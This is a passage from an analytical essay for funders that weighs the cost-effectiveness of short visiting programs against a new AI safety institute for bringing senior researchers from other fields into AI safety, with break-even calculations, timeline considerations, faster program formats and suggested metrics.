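The institute's four new seniors supply 20 senior-years between them, so each added senior-year costs $2.5 million:

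$50 million ÷ 20 = $2.5 million

To match this, the program has to add 1.2 senior-years:

$3 million ÷ $2.5 million = 1.2

If p is the share of visitors who change subject because of the program, then:

25 × p × 0.5 × 5 = 1.2

p = 1.2 ÷ 62.5 ≈ 0.02

About 2 per cent of the visitors would have to change subject. That is half a person, or one person for every two programs.

This leaves out the safety researchers who teach the visitors and suggest problems. Suppose ten of them attend for four months and get none of their own work done. The field loses 3.3 senior-years:

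10 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.3

The program now has to add 4.5 senior-years to do as well as the institute:

p = (1.2 + 3.3) ÷ 62.5 ≈ 0.07

About 7 per cent of the visitors, or just under two people, would have to change subject. The lost senior-years, at $2.5 million each, are worth about $8 million, far more than the program's budget.

The true loss is probably smaller, since researchers can do some of their own work at a program and may learn from the visitors. The organisers can also ask for less of their time. If each of the ten comes for only one month, the required share falls to about 3 per cent. But if a program has too few safety researchers, the visitors will have to guess which problems matter.

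The result depends on the other assumptions too:

| What changes | Share who must change subject | Share if ten existing seniors each lose four months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 7% |
| All eight of the institute's seniors are new to the field | 4% | 9% |
| Only one of the eight is new | 0.5% | 6% |
| The program's funder also pays each person who changes subject $192,000 a year for computing | 2% | 9% |
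| People who change subject give a quarter of their time for two years | 10% | 36% |

The last row should worry a funder most. A professor who writes one paper and keeps up a mild interest adds very little, and a program whose visitors all did this would need nine of them to change subject. Paying for computing makes much less difference, so saving that money would be a mistake if it meant losing the professor.

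There is hardly any evidence on what share of fellows change subject because of a fellowship. If Simon Goldstein was the only one of the twelve philosophy fellows to do so, the share was about 8 per cent.

The institute's total is also uncertain. If two of its four new senior researchers would have entered AI safety anyway, it adds only ten senior-years, at a cost of $5 million each.

One program is cheap, but a funder can't keep buying more at the same price. Fifty million dollars would pay for sixteen programs, which would need 400 senior outside researchers. If each program also took four months from ten senior safety researchers, the sixteen would take 53 years of their working time. A funder with $50 million might therefore spend the first few million on a program and still have good reasons to spend much of the rest on an institute.

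### Juniors and the institute's own research

Counting only added senior-years leaves out the junior researchers whom the seniors supervise. Suppose each of the institute's four new seniors supervises three juniors for five years, and these juniors would otherwise have had no supervisor in the field. That adds 60 junior-years. If a junior-year is worth a quarter of a senior-year, the institute's total rises from 20 to 35 senior-years.

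Visitors who change subject can supervise juniors too. If each supervises one student for four years, the visitor's contribution rises from 2.5 to 3.5. The program then breaks even when 2.4 per cent of visitors change subject, or 6 per cent if it takes up the time of existing seniors. Counting juniors makes little difference because both the program and the institute gain from it.

An institute would make more difference if universities refused to let their professors supervise students in AI safety. It would also do better than a semester program if its senior researchers could take on many more junior researchers than a professor who has to teach.

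The measure also leaves out the work of the four seniors the institute hires from within the field, who may accomplish more with engineers and good colleagues than they did before. A 25 per cent gain in their productivity would be worth another five senior-years, and would raise the program's break-even share only from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent.

But total years of research are a poor measure when a project needs one team to stay together. Ten professors in ten cities who each give half their time can't easily build and test a large system. An institute could be worth its higher price if the funder has such a project in mind and a suitable person to lead it.

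### How much time is left

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this the group means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

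A program with a two-year lead time, approved in December 2026, would receive its first visitors in December 2028. If the forecast is right, AI would by then be doing most of the research the visitors had come to learn.

The forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

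They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Several simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, all before December 2028.

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. But the group has also moved its forecasts earlier more than once. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

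A funder doesn't have to accept any one date. If there is a fair chance that human research will matter much less after 2028, work started in 2027 is worth more than the same work started in 2029. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues want, would make slower plans more useful again.

A short horizon reduces the value of both a program and an institute. Suppose only the first three years after the decision count. The institute hires two of its four new seniors after one year and the other two after two years, so it adds six senior-years. If it has spent $30 million by then, each senior-year costs $5 million.

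A program that starts after 18 months and lasts four months leaves 14 months for its visitors to use what they learned. Each visitor who changes subject and works on the new one half-time adds about seven months of work. To match the institute, 4 per cent of visitors would have to change subject, or 27 per cent if ten existing senior researchers lose four months each. If the program starts after four months instead, these percentages fall to 2 and 13.

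### Faster programs

Several organisations have started programs quickly. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) announced a three-day meeting in London about twelve weeks before it began. The meeting aimed partly to attract experts in complexity theory, learning and software verification who had never worked on AI safety. It was part of the same effort as a new £15 million research fund, so newcomers who found a problem they liked could apply for money to work on it.

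Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) set a 22 June deadline for mathematicians to apply to a three-week course that began on 10 August, and offered a $5,000 allowance for travel and housing. MATS closed applications on 6 September for its winter 2027 fellowship, which starts on 19 January.

KITP, the physics institute in Santa Barbara, runs "rapid response" workshops when a discovery needs immediate attention. According to KITP's *submit a workshop proposal*, organisers can apply at any time and should hear back within weeks. The workshops have 10 to 30 participants, usually last two weeks and should start within about six months of the proposal. KITP has held at least eighteen since 2006, including one on the first black holes detected by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory.

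| Program | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Iliad's course, August 2026 | Application deadline to first day | Seven weeks |
| AI Security Institute's conference, October 2025 | Public announcement to first day | Twelve weeks |
| MAISI's first semester, January 2027 | Public announcement to start | About four months |
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | Application deadline to first day | Four and a half months |
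| KITP's rapid workshops | Proposal to first day | About six months or less |

Most of these figures understate the full lead time because the organisers already had staff and had done some planning. A new funder would probably need several more months, or could ask one of these organisations to run the program.

Established program hosts are also experimenting with shorter formats. SLMath's *Spring 2027 Call for Membership* offers visits of one to four weeks to new month-long programs. But a shorter program doesn't necessarily start sooner, since Kannan set the same earliest date for the Simons Institute's short programs as for its semesters.

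A two-week workshop takes much less time from existing researchers than a semester does. Suppose it costs $500,000, starts after six months and brings together ten safety researchers and 25 senior researchers from other fields. Over a three-year horizon, it would match the institute if only 1.6 per cent of the visitors switched to AI safety. But two weeks may be too short for even one visitor to find a good problem. A funder could invite the most interested people back for a longer stay or send them to an existing program.

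### Whether quantum computing is a good guide

Quantum computing is a single case, and its early meetings are well known partly because the field succeeded. Other semester programs presumably covered subjects that later faded. AI safety also differs from quantum computing in ways that affect the choice.

In 1996 nobody had a useful quantum computer, so a visitor to Santa Barbara missed little by being away from a company laboratory. But today AI companies control the most advanced AI models. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who took leave to join OpenAI, thinks the best place to work on AI safety is inside a machine learning laboratory (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*).

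Tsimerman nevertheless helped found MAISI soon afterwards, so he evidently thinks mathematicians can also contribute from outside. They can look for definitions, prove theorems and study smaller models without access to a company's newest system. A secure institute has a better chance of getting access for work that needs such a system, though Resolution notes that an AI company might be unable to share a model if someone else also has a say in who can use it.

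A company could avoid this problem by hosting visitors itself. OpenAI's safety fellowship for external researchers runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, about the length of a semester, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. But the company would also choose the visitors, and might leave out its strongest critics.

Pay is another difference. Caltech's quantum institute had little competition for postdocs. In AI, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026) that the top 1 per cent of scientists in industry who publish papers earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Top industry earnings rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, they report, while top academic earnings rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. These sums are in 2015 dollars.

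A semester program doesn't have to match these salaries. A professor who turns down company offers because of tenure, students or family may still accept an invitation for a few months. An institute has to compete with those companies for full-time staff. The pay gap is for AI researchers, though, and many philosophers and pure mathematicians have fewer lucrative alternatives.

A program might also train professors whom companies then hire. If those professors work on safety there, the field still gains years of work from senior researchers, but perhaps less of it is open. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more.

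Much of AI safety is experimental, while the best-known papers from Santa Barbara in 1996 were theoretical. Experiments were one of the main reasons for building permanent quantum institutes, since visitors could not keep using facilities such as Waterloo's specially designed laboratories after they went home.

AI experiments are easier to move, except for safety work on a company's commercial models. A professor can rent computing over the internet and continue from Texas with the same code and open models. The difficulty is paying for the computing and finding good engineers, and a funder can help with both after a semester program.

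AI now does some of the research in AI safety, which it could not do for quantum computing in the 1990s. Resolution's founders cite an AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as a sign that AI can help with alignment theory. If AI can prove the theorems, spending years recruiting mathematicians may seem to have little point.

The founders reply that research also takes judgement, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They warn that mistakes can be very hard to catch when research depends on judgement, so experienced people may be most useful for checking what AI produces. AI could also help visitors learn the field faster, leaving more of the semester for research.

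This is a reasonable answer for the next year or two, but it gets weaker if AI acquires the same judgement. It is also a reason to spend more on computing. A senior researcher who directs many AI agents may cost far more in computing than in salary, whether at an institute or a university. Resolution was prepared to raise at least ten times its initial target if its early research went well.

### Mixed plans

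A funder can pay for a program first and found an institute only if the program meets set targets. This limits the loss if few suitable people want to join. If there is a one in three chance of meeting the targets, the expected cost is about $20 million:

$3 million + $50 million ÷ 3 ≈ $20 million

The program also gives the funder time to see who works well together and who could direct an institute. But organisers who hope to run a $50 million institute have a strong reason to call their program a success, so someone else should judge the results.

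The main disadvantage of running a program first is the wait. A program that starts after 18 months, lasts four months and gets a year of follow-up would delay the decision by almost three years, and opening the institute would then take perhaps another year. Starting the program after four months would save more than a year. The funder could also look for a director while the program is running, and start small, as Caltech did.

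Organizers could also repeat the program and hold reunions. The Simons Foundation's symposia bring people together for up to three weeklong meetings on one topic, two years apart, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls*. That schedule may suit mathematics but is too slow for AI safety if the next two years matter most. A reunion every four to six months would be better.

Reunions are cheap, but they take up existing researchers' time. Suppose a week's reunion costs $100,000 and ten safety researchers attend. At $2.5 million per senior-year, the money is worth two weeks of senior work, and the researchers' time adds another ten. To break even, the reunion has to add twelve weeks of senior work. Keeping one half-time professor in the field for about six more months would do that, which seems quite achievable.

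A research network is a good way to support people after they have changed subject. Suppose two programs produce five such people, and the funder gives each $200,000 a year for students, travel and computing. This costs $5 million over five years. If they would otherwise have stopped after two years, the network adds 7.5 senior-years:

5 × 0.5 × 3 = 7.5

Each costs about $670,000, much less than at the institute. A network of people who would have stayed anyway would add nothing, so the funder should prioritize those who need the money to stay.

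Networks can take months to set up. The Simons Foundation asked for letters of intent for its research collaborations by 29 October 2025, ten months before the awards were to start on 1 September 2026. A small network of people who met at a program could start much sooner, because the funder would already know them.

MAISI's first visitors arrive in January 2027, and Resolution already has money for an institute, so nobody starting now has to begin from nothing. A new funder's best first step may be to offer MAISI's visitors money to continue their research when they return home. This would avoid most of the lead time of a new program and provide some evidence by the end of 2027 about how many professors change subject. A second program could then concentrate on people MAISI doesn't invite, such as computer scientists or economists.

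If the main shortage is secure access to models or a team of engineers, the funder should support an institute instead, preferably an existing one that can use the money sooner. Founding another general AI safety institute would make sense only if its director could name several senior outside researchers who were ready to join and would not go to Resolution or RESI.

### What to measure

The funder should record what share of their working time the visitors spend on AI safety before they arrive, then ask again 6, 12 and 24 months after the program ends or the institute opens. Asking how many hours they spent on it last month is better than asking whether they are still interested, since almost everyone will politely say yes to that.

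| | Semester program | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | How many visitors have a problem they are still working on, a collaborator in the field and a date for their next meeting? | Is the director working full-time? How many outside seniors have accepted jobs? |
| 12 months | How many spend at least a quarter of their time on AI safety? How many have a student or grant for it? | How many seniors have started? How many came from outside the field? |
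| 24 months | How many senior-years has the program added, after subtracting the time existing researchers lost? | How many has the institute added? Have the former employers of its other seniors replaced them? |

At 24 months, the funder should also ask a few researchers with no connection to the program or institute to read its best work and judge whether anyone in the field would miss that work if it didn't exist.

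Chance makes the targets harder to set. If every visitor has a 2 per cent chance of changing subject, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 25 will:

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

Programs could therefore be worth their cost on average even if most of them produced nobody. The funder would need results from several programs to tell a 2 per cent rate from zero.

A stricter target is easier to test. The funder could repeat a program only if at least two visitors are spending a quarter of their time on AI safety after a year. The program would have about a 9 per cent chance of missing this target if the true rate is 15 per cent, and about a 17 per cent chance of meeting it if the true rate is 3 per cent. Two visitors would also roughly make up for ten existing senior researchers each losing four months, provided the two later give half their time to AI safety and continue for five years.

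The funder might stop expanding the institute if fewer than two senior researchers from outside have started within 12 months, or fewer than four within 24. The director should know these limits before taking the job, since they will affect whom to hire first.

These counts still don't show who would have changed subject anyway. If the organisers have 40 equally suitable candidates for 25 places, they can choose by drawing lots and ask all 40 the same questions later. With one draw, they could detect only a large effect. But if MAISI and other hosts did the same and pooled their results, funders could estimate how many professors a semester program brings into the field.
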